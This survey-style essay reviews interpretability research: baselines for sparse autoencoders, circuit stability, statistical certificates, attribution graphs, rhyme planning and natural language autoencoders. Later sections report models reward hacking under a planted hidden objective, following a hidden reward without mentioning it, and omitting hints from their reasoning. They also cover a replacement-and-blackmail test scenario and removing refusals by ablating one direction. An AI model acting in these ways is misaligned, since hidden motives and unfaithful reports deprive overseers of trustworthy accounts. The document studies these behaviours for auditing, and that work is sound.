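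Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the rebuilt activation. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a further version the decoder's directions could move, but only within a fixed distance of their random starting points. On activations from two language models, these baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on all four standard measures:

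| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well automatic labels fit | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with movable directions is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, it could still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to its start, which is high in a space of thousands of dimensions. The baselines show that a score of 0.90 for labels is weak evidence that trained autoencoders have learned the model's own features, because a heavily restricted one gets 0.87. They don't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

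Training the autoencoder twice is a check that takes less compute. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. An older type of autoencoder was more stable. A feature that appears under every seed is a better candidate for something real, but features for single words would presumably do so too, even in a random network.

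### How much circuits vary

Circuits have a similar problem. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a published circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts, and that researchers rarely report how far it would move with another sample. The usual procedure starts by scoring each connection $e$ on each prompt $x$:

$$S(e, x, x') = Y_{e \leftarrow x'}(x) - Y(x)$$

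where $Y(x)$ is the model's output score on the prompt, and $Y_{e \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the score after patching in that connection's value from an altered prompt $x'$. Researchers average these scores over the prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages.

Méloux and his co-authors tested the procedure on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, using the indirect-object task and two others. They drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search again on each. They also reworded the prompts and varied the settings of the method. To compare two circuits with connections $E_1$ and $E_2$, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either:

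$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 would score 0.33, because they have 150 distinct connections between them. The results were highly unstable at every stage. A connection's effect varied widely from prompt to prompt, even when calculated exactly. The fast approximations that most researchers use added noise, and small changes in the data or settings then produced very different circuits.

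Variation between prompts may reflect how the model works rather than a fault in the evidence. If a connection shifts the output by 2 on half the prompts and by 0 on the rest, its average effect of 1 describes no single run well. This variation becomes a problem when researchers compare the average with a cut-off to decide whether the connection belongs in the circuit. With a sample of 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.1, so if the cut-off is also about 1, the connection will be included for only about half of such samples.

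Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variation that they think call for different responses. First, circuits change with a new sample of similar prompts, and a better search method reduced this substantially. Second, circuits change when the prompts are reworded. Wu et al. attribute this to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different wordings, so a better method wouldn't remove it. Third, a circuit's scores vary widely between single prompts, as Miller and colleagues also found. Wu et al. consider this largely harmless, because the worst scores often come from the way researchers define the score. For example, if the full model's output favors the right name by only 0.01 and the circuit's favors it by 1, the circuit scores 10,000% when measured as a percentage of the full model, although both get the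 answer right.

The second kind matters most for mechanism claims. People can phrase the same task in many ways, and a circuit found with one template may explain little about how the model handles other phrasings.

### The price of a claim

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general lower limit on the number of interventions needed to establish a claim about a mechanism. The limit applies to claims that some quantity exceeds a threshold, for example that swapping a certain set of heads changes the model's answer more than 90% of the time. A certificate is a rule for when, if ever, to accept such a claim as results come in. It has error level $\alpha$ if the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most $\alpha$, whatever the real mechanism is and however long the experiment runs.

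The cost depends on how hard it is to tell the real model from models for which the claim is false. Write $\theta$ for the real mechanism, $\theta'$ for one that falsifies the claim, $P^a$ for the probabilities of the results of experiment $a$, and $w_a$ for the share of trials spent on it. Then

$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

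KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average trial gives for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. $D^*$ is therefore the evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, under the best possible mix of experiments. A certificate that is sure to succeed when the claim is true needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the top line is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1. If an average trial supplies 0.1 units of evidence, 20-to-1 odds take at least 30 trials. At 0.001 units per trial, they take about 3,000.

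If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can tell the two models apart. He and colleagues built a network with feedback loops and a simple chain without any, which gave identical outputs for every input at a particular delay. Even a billion trials could not distinguish the two using only inputs and outputs at that delay. Recording a single unit inside gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

For a claim about heads, each trial either succeeds or fails, and the formula becomes concrete. If a set succeeds with probability $p$ and the threshold is $\tau$, then

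$$D^* = p \ln\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}$$

With a threshold of 0.9 and a true success rate of 0.94, the minimum is 293 trials. It rises to 5,230 for a true rate of 0.91 and about 21,200 for 0.905, since halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. In the circuit claims that He and colleagues tested, practical certificates took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum number of trials.

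Many researchers skip this and just check whether any of their candidate circuits passes on a batch of prompts. He and colleagues tried that on six GPT-2 models, with thresholds half a percentage point above what the best circuit could reach, so the claim that a circuit met the threshold was always false. Using this method, researchers would have accepted this false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. When hundreds of candidates are tested on the same prompts, some will pass by luck, as in the salmon study. The certificates produced no false positives in 3,600 audits.

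### Claims certified in language models

The GPT-2 models also show that accuracy is a poor guide to a model's circuits. One was OpenAI's GPT-2 small, and the other five had the same design but were trained by another group from different random starts. All six got 98.9% to 99.8% of the indirect-object sentences right. He and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differed only in which name occurs twice, and copied the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token from one run to the other. They counted the copy as a success if the model then preferred the answer to the prompt the outputs came from.

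In each of the five newer models, one pair of heads succeeded more than 90% of the time. In GPT-2 small no pair did, and the smallest sufficient set had three heads. All three are S-Inhibition Heads in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by other means, which supports both studies well. Both circuit sizes can be correct for the same model, because three heads can be enough to switch the answer even if 26 help to produce it.

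The finding that GPT-2 small needs three heads depends somewhat on the threshold. Its best set of three succeeded 90.5% of the time, just over the threshold, and a threshold of 95% would have required four heads. Certifying the set of three took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In one of the newer models, the best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time, and certifying it took a median of 391 interventions.

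He and colleagues then audited seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, on three tasks. For each combination of model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot. Before the main experiment, they wrote down the claims, all of the form "at most this many heads suffice", with a predicted range for the number of interventions each would take. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. The ranges were meant to hold 80% of them, so they were slightly wider than necessary.

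Certifying that no smaller set suffices takes much more computation than certifying that a given set does, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took around a thousand interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Where researchers had enough compute to certify both claims, they could state a circuit's size exactly. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, and the middle-sized model needed two heads while the smaller and larger ones needed three.

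A certificate settles the claim as written, which is usually narrower than the claim people want. Several things remain open:

- The 5% error level applies to each claim separately. Someone who audited 223 false claims could expect up to about 11 to pass. A fresh sample of prompts confirmed every certified set here, which makes that unlikely in this case.
- The prompts came from fixed templates, and Wu and his co-authors' results suggest that other wordings may use other heads.
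- A set that works on 90% of prompts may fail on one in ten, so the certificate doesn't settle a run claim about any particular prompt.
- Nothing in the certificate says what the heads compute.

An audit of refusals shows the last point most clearly. In five models, using 120 to 200 queries per model, He and colleagues certified that for more than 90% of harmful requests, removing one direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing. Refusals fell from between 65% and 91% of requests to at most 1.4%. But they counted a reply as a refusal only if one of a list of phrases appeared in its first 12 tokens, so an incoherent reply would also have counted as not refusing. The certificate is sound evidence that the refusal phrases depend on that direction. Other experiments are needed to determine whether the direction represents harm, the model's decision to refuse, or a habit of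 opening replies with an apology.

### Proofs that depend on an explanation

For some small networks, researchers can use compact proofs instead of an error rate, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did for the group-multiplication networks. For example, a network that picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs. If the proposed explanation is that one head always attends most to the largest number, researchers can check that property directly from the weights, without checking most of the inputs individually.

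An explanation of how a model works can be graded by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the model. In 2024 Jason Gross and his colleagues did this for small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list, using 102 proof strategies. They found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of it led to a higher proven minimum.

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models. Suppose an explanation describes ten components, each with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. In practice the errors mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the case where all ten have the same sign and add up to 1. With thousands of components the guarantee becomes worthless even if the explanation is nearly right, so a weak guarantee is poor evidence against an explanation. A strong guarantee is still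 excellent evidence for one.

### Networks with known answers

Researchers use null models to measure how often a method finds something that isn't there. To measure how often it misses a real mechanism, they need to test it on networks whose mechanism they already know, much as Jonas and Kording tested methods on the microprocessor.

One source of models with known algorithms is Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and his colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023. It translates a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts characters, into the weights of a transformer. Since the programmer wrote the algorithm, anyone can compare it with an interpretability method's results. Even when the algorithm is known, the right circuit can depend on the kind of ablation, as it did in the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues used.

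Compiled weights look very different from trained ones because the compiler gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, instead uses small transformers trained to contain a planted circuit. Training rewards a network when swapping activations inside the circuit has the effect expected from the algorithm it implements, and when changing activations outside the circuit has no effect. The resulting weights are more like those of ordinary trained models, and researchers still know the mechanism in advance.

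A third approach is to plant a motive in a model and test whether investigators can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and found the objective using sparse autoencoders, tests of behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The result is encouraging, but all the teams studied the same model, so three out of four isn't a success rate across models. The successful teams also combined several tools, so the result doesn't measure how well interpretability would have worked alone.

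A common objection to these tests is that planted mechanisms may be easier to find than natural ones. People plant tidy algorithms with a few named steps, which are also what their methods are designed to find. The hidden objective came from concentrated training on a single theme, and an objective that emerged by accident might be weaker and more spread out. If the objection is right, a failure on a planted mechanism is more informative than a success. A method that can't find an easy target probably won't find a hard one, but success on an easy target shows only that the method can work in some cases.

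Some planted targets, however, may be harder to recover than natural ones. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding up known features, so they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. They packed 3,200 random directions into a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Real features may be less crowded, or arranged in ways that make them easier to separate. But they also made the task easier by configuring the autoencoders with the exact number of features and the number to use at once, which nobody knows for a real model.

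When all the features were equally common, one of the four autoencoder designs recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none (one matched 3 out of 3,200). Yet these three reconstructed about 67% of the variation in the activations, which many researchers would consider a reasonably good result.

In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as in language. The rarest appeared in about three of every million examples and the most common in about six of every hundred. All four designs now rebuilt 71% of the variation, so that measure did not distinguish them. The best design recovered 43% of the features. The others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones, but an auditor looking for deception is usually looking for something rare.

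## Evidence from a substitute model or a verbal report

The features an autoencoder misses matter more when researchers use the features it found as a substitute for the model. Lindsey and colleagues used such a substitute in the rhyme study, then tested the result on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Researchers can also have a language model describe activations in English, or ask a model how it reached an answer. All of this evidence is indirect, so its value depends on how well researchers can check it against the computation itself.

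### How a replacement model works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method. They keep a transformer's attention and replace its feed-forward parts with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a network whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the strengths of the features there are

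$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the feed-forward output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Training adjusts the matrices so that the estimates are close to the real outputs and few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

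If researchers run the model on these estimates alone, errors build up from layer to layer. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

That is too low for explaining a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local" replacement for each prompt. They copy the attention proportions from the original run and add an error term wherever the transcoder's estimate was off. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the same correction. The local replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was. Even a transcoder with no features would produce a match,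 because the error terms would supply everything it missed.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier parts $s$:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives 1.0 from "Texas" features, 0.6 from "say a capital" features and 0.4 from error terms. Half of its input then comes from "Texas" features, and the fifth from error terms is unexplained. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions from the prompt to the output. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand and label the groups.

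For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for Haiku had one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin". To test the longer path, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku itself and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

### What the graphs leave out

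An error term has no incoming connections, so researchers can see that something unexplained affected the output but can't trace where it came from. Graphs also show what an attention head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token. They omit inactive features, which can be needed to explain why something didn't happen. In one test, Haiku spelled out "BOMB" from the first letters of other words and began to give instructions before refusing. The graph did not show why it hadn't refused sooner.

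Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and they think even those cases explain only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They also warn that finding no dangerous computation in a model with this method would be only very modest evidence of safety.

The transcoder may also reach the right result by different steps from the model's. On an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, a simpler transcoder that treats each layer separately produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" steps, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it would hide any back-and-forth in the real model, where Copenhagen and Denmark features may take turns reinforcing each other. *Cross-Layer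 Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits, and the usual penalty on active features favored this change. The study offers only preliminary evidence that the same happens in real language models, but its result is a reason for caution about any claim that a model computes one thing before another.

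Researchers therefore have to test the graphs on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effect of changing them, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results. However, some of their checks provide no evidence for the graph. When they change a feature, they hold the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer agree with the graph. They consider changes in the model's output the best evidence.

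Ameisen and colleagues also compared graphs with models over many interventions. The influence of one feature on another, calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A long chain in a graph therefore deserves less trust than a single step.

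### The evidence that Claude planned its rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back through the graph and found important features at the line break. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line.

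They tested this on Haiku by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a "green" feature from another poem, trying each token position in turn. The change affected the ending only when they made it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "fall", the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green."

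These results show that the activations at the line break can determine the last word. But a model could pass both tests by storing a candidate rhyme there and not using it until the last word. To find out whether Haiku chooses earlier words to lead up to the rhyme, Lindsey and colleagues traced what caused it to write "like" in "like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the earlier wording changed to suit the other candidate, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is the best evidence for "planning" as Maar and colleagues define it, although it comes from a few examples.

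Maar and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in open models without a transcoder. To push a model from one rhyme family to another, they averaged its activations at a given token over 85 first lines from each family and added the scaled difference:

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar x_{\text{new}} - \bar x_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Adding $s$ at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. This alone is weak evidence of a plan, because if the edit makes "pain" look like "sick", the model could write its line as usual and find a rhyme for "sick" at the end. But the edit also changed the words in the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and had the model supply the last word again, as in their earlier test. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

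Adding $s$ at the line break, where Haiku's planning features were, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues patched the outputs of two attention heads from a steered run into an unsteered one. This reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they usually affect the next word only towards the end of the second line.

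The timing of rhyme planning seems to vary between models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced couplets in the Qwen-3 family and found that the larger models start the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending make the model attend back to the rhyme information in the first line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and compared their accuracy at the line break and at the first token of the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, the line break's advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Among the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, only the largest had a clear advantage. A probe's accuracy shows only that information about the rhyme is decodable.

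I think the claim about Haiku's "rabbit" couplet is well supported, but the general claim that language models settle on a rhyme before they write the line is not, because many of the open models seem to store the rhyme somewhere else or use it late.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the same couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and their natural language autoencoders. Call the copy of the model that turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ the verbalizer, and the copy that turns the text back into an activation the reconstructor, $R$. Training reduces the average squared error,

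$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

and the researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Before this training, both copies learned from examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was prompted to read snippets of text and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where each snippet broke off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt is leading. The verbalizer's later descriptions kept much of the examples' style, so their talk of a model's thoughts is partly an effect of how the verbalizer learned to write.

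At the line break after "grab it", the descriptions for Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this mattered, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results. Then they added it to the real activation at the line break:

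$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located planning.

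The edited text contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the edit may have made those words more likely with no plan involved. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit contained no number that the model could copy. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earn a reward, then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment appears not to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

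### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The training score applies to the whole text, so a false sentence barely lowers it if that sentence hardly affects the rebuilt activation. Suppose the topic of a passage accounts for 70% of the variation in the activations, and whether the model suspects it is being tested accounts for 1%. A description that gets the topic right and the suspicion wrong could score 0.70, compared with 0.71 for one that gets both right, even though the suspicion may be the only part an auditor cares about.

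A false sentence can even improve the reconstruction. If a passage is about a Korean dynasty and the description names a king the passage never mentions, the reconstructor can still infer the dynasty from the name. In early experiments without the worked examples, the reconstruction improved even as some verbalizers' text became garbled.

To test whether the two copies had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

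They also measured confabulation, meaning claims about the input that are plainly false. In the rhyme case, one description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another Claude model extracted checkable claims from descriptions and compared them with the text. False claims were common, and training did not make them rarer. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be a good test of any single claim.

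These checks work because anyone can compare a description with the prompt, but the prompt doesn't show whether the model was "weighing both options." The error rate for claims like that could be lower or higher than for claims about the prompt. Repetition is also weaker evidence for them, since the verbalizer could repeat the same plausible guess at every token.

### Whether the describer reads the activation

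A verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might recognise the general subject from an activation and fill in the rest from its own knowledge. In 2025 Millicent Li and colleagues tested earlier methods of this kind and found that a verbalizer could succeed on the usual benchmarks without access to the studied model's activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge instead of the studied model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model could probably pass five of their own tests by reading the full prompt.

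Their verbalizer receives one activation and never the prompt, which limits the information available to it. Steering provides more direct evidence. When they added a direction associated with being tested to the activations of Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned testing more often on all six sets of prompts, and when they subtracted it, the descriptions mentioned testing less often. The verbalizer therefore responds to this information in the activations, at least when researchers have put it there.

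Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing experiment on a version of Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective that Marks and his colleagues had planted, which was to exploit flaws in scoring systems. The model's training data included an invented Oxford study of 52 such flaws, for example a preference for recipes with chocolate. An AI agent investigated the model and won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these flaws. Agents with the descriptions but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. The researchers had extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

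The verbalizer in this experiment began as a copy of the target, so its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. When it wrote of "known reward model biases", it might have been drawing on that knowledge instead of the activation. However, verbalizers trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the scoring systems, and Lindsey and colleagues had likewise found no feature for those biases in the later layers. This counts against pure guessing, because the layer shouldn't matter so much if the text came only from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

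The source of the verbalizer's knowledge hardly matters for finding a hidden motive, because the verbalizer originally got that knowledge from the target. A claim about a particular run depends heavily on the source, because the verbalizer could mention the study even if the target never used it on that run.

Researchers have also trained describers, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations. An auditor can ask one whether a model is aware of being tested, but the question itself gives the oracle something to guess from. In trials by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording the question changed scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle confidently invented a reason about memorable brand names. A description produced without a question is better evidence, because no question suggested its content,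 such as a mention of Russian.

### A description that led to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

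They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to long before the reply, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer that mentioned foreign languages at random wouldn't produce this pattern.

The model seemed to persistently treat the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some of its training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

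This case is more convincing than most because the descriptions led to faulty examples that people could inspect without trusting the verbalizer. Finding them doesn't prove that they caused the switching. Proving that would require training the model without them. Finding them also doesn't show that each description was accurate.

In another case, descriptions and an attribution graph supported the same account. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. The graph was consistent with this, and showed that the model's own answer influenced the reply more than the calculator's did. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took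 this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

### Claims of unspoken test awareness

The same method produced the claim that Opus 4.6 "believed, but did not say" that it was in a test. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. It could blackmail him but doesn't. Its written reasoning in the published example never mentions a test, but one of the method's descriptions reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

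Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this is by taking 50 random tokens from each response and counting the response as aware if the description of any one of them referred to a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% on the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on its website. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output.

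The percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If the descriptions falsely mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, independently each time, then

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

so about 5% of responses would count as aware by mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the choice of 50 tokens arbitrary and say the figures are useful only for comparing conditions.

They checked whether the rate moved as expected when they changed how test-like the situation was. It was higher on tests than in real use, and it moved in the direction of the steering. On all eleven sets of prompts that they rewrote to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were within noise. These results support the view that the descriptions pick up something related to testing, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. One description counted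 as aware read "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise the format of a familiar problem without concluding that nobody will use its answer. The rewriting also removed features such as lettered answer options, so a verbalizer that only described the format would have shown the same drop.

### Asking the model

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their graph shows two parallel paths that together give 95. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

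Haiku's account was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph has no step for carrying, and the account leaves out the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. The model would probably give the same schoolbook explanation for an answer that someone else had supplied.

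A model produces written reasoning before its answer and can use it, so people often trust it more than a later explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found that its accuracy varies. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku computing the root as it claimed. For the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the method could have missed one.

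In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4, and the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which, according to the graph, it got by dividing 4 by 5. The researchers confirmed that Haiku's answer depended on the suggestion by suppressing the features involved, and also by changing the suggested answer, after which Haiku's reasoning arrived at the new one. Changing the suggestion requires no access to the model's internals. In the square-root problem, changing it made no difference to the final answer.

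In a larger test in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions with and without hints to the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Similarly, in the 2026 test of odd and even numbers, the promised reward changed what Opus 4.6 did, and the model never mentioned it.

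Introspection is harder to test, because a model may work out a plausible answer from the conversation without any access to its own states. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this by adding a direction for a concept to a model's activations, with no clue to the concept in the conversation, and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it hardly ever reported an injected thought when there was none. In a second experiment, he put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. It usually said no. When he also added the direction for "bread" to its earlier activations, it more often said yes and made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal states, and changing those states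 led it to give a false account.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) measured a model's activations along a chosen direction as it read various sentences, then showed it those sentences with the resulting labels. The model could then label new sentences for some directions, mainly those that had a recognisable meaning or accounted for a large share of the variation. When a label follows the sentence's meaning, a reader could also guess it from the text, so injection is the better test of introspection.

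### When the two accounts disagree

In the addition case, the researchers' account deserves more trust than Haiku's explanation because it predicted the results of interventions. Coming from inside the model would not be enough reason to prefer it. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, keeping the right tens digit but changing the last digit as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. So the last digit and the size of the sum do seem to have separate paths, but the account isn't exact.

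A model's explanation also loses credibility if it stays the same when the cause of the answer changes. If Haiku's explanation describes calculating a cosine whichever answer the user suggests, it is no evidence that Haiku calculated one. Doubting the explanation for this reason doesn't show that any particular attribution graph is right.

Sometimes the model's own statement is the better evidence. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6's writing showed suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did. The 50 sampled tokens often didn't include the short passage where the model wrote that it suspected a test, and the descriptions of tokens right next to such passages didn't mention one.

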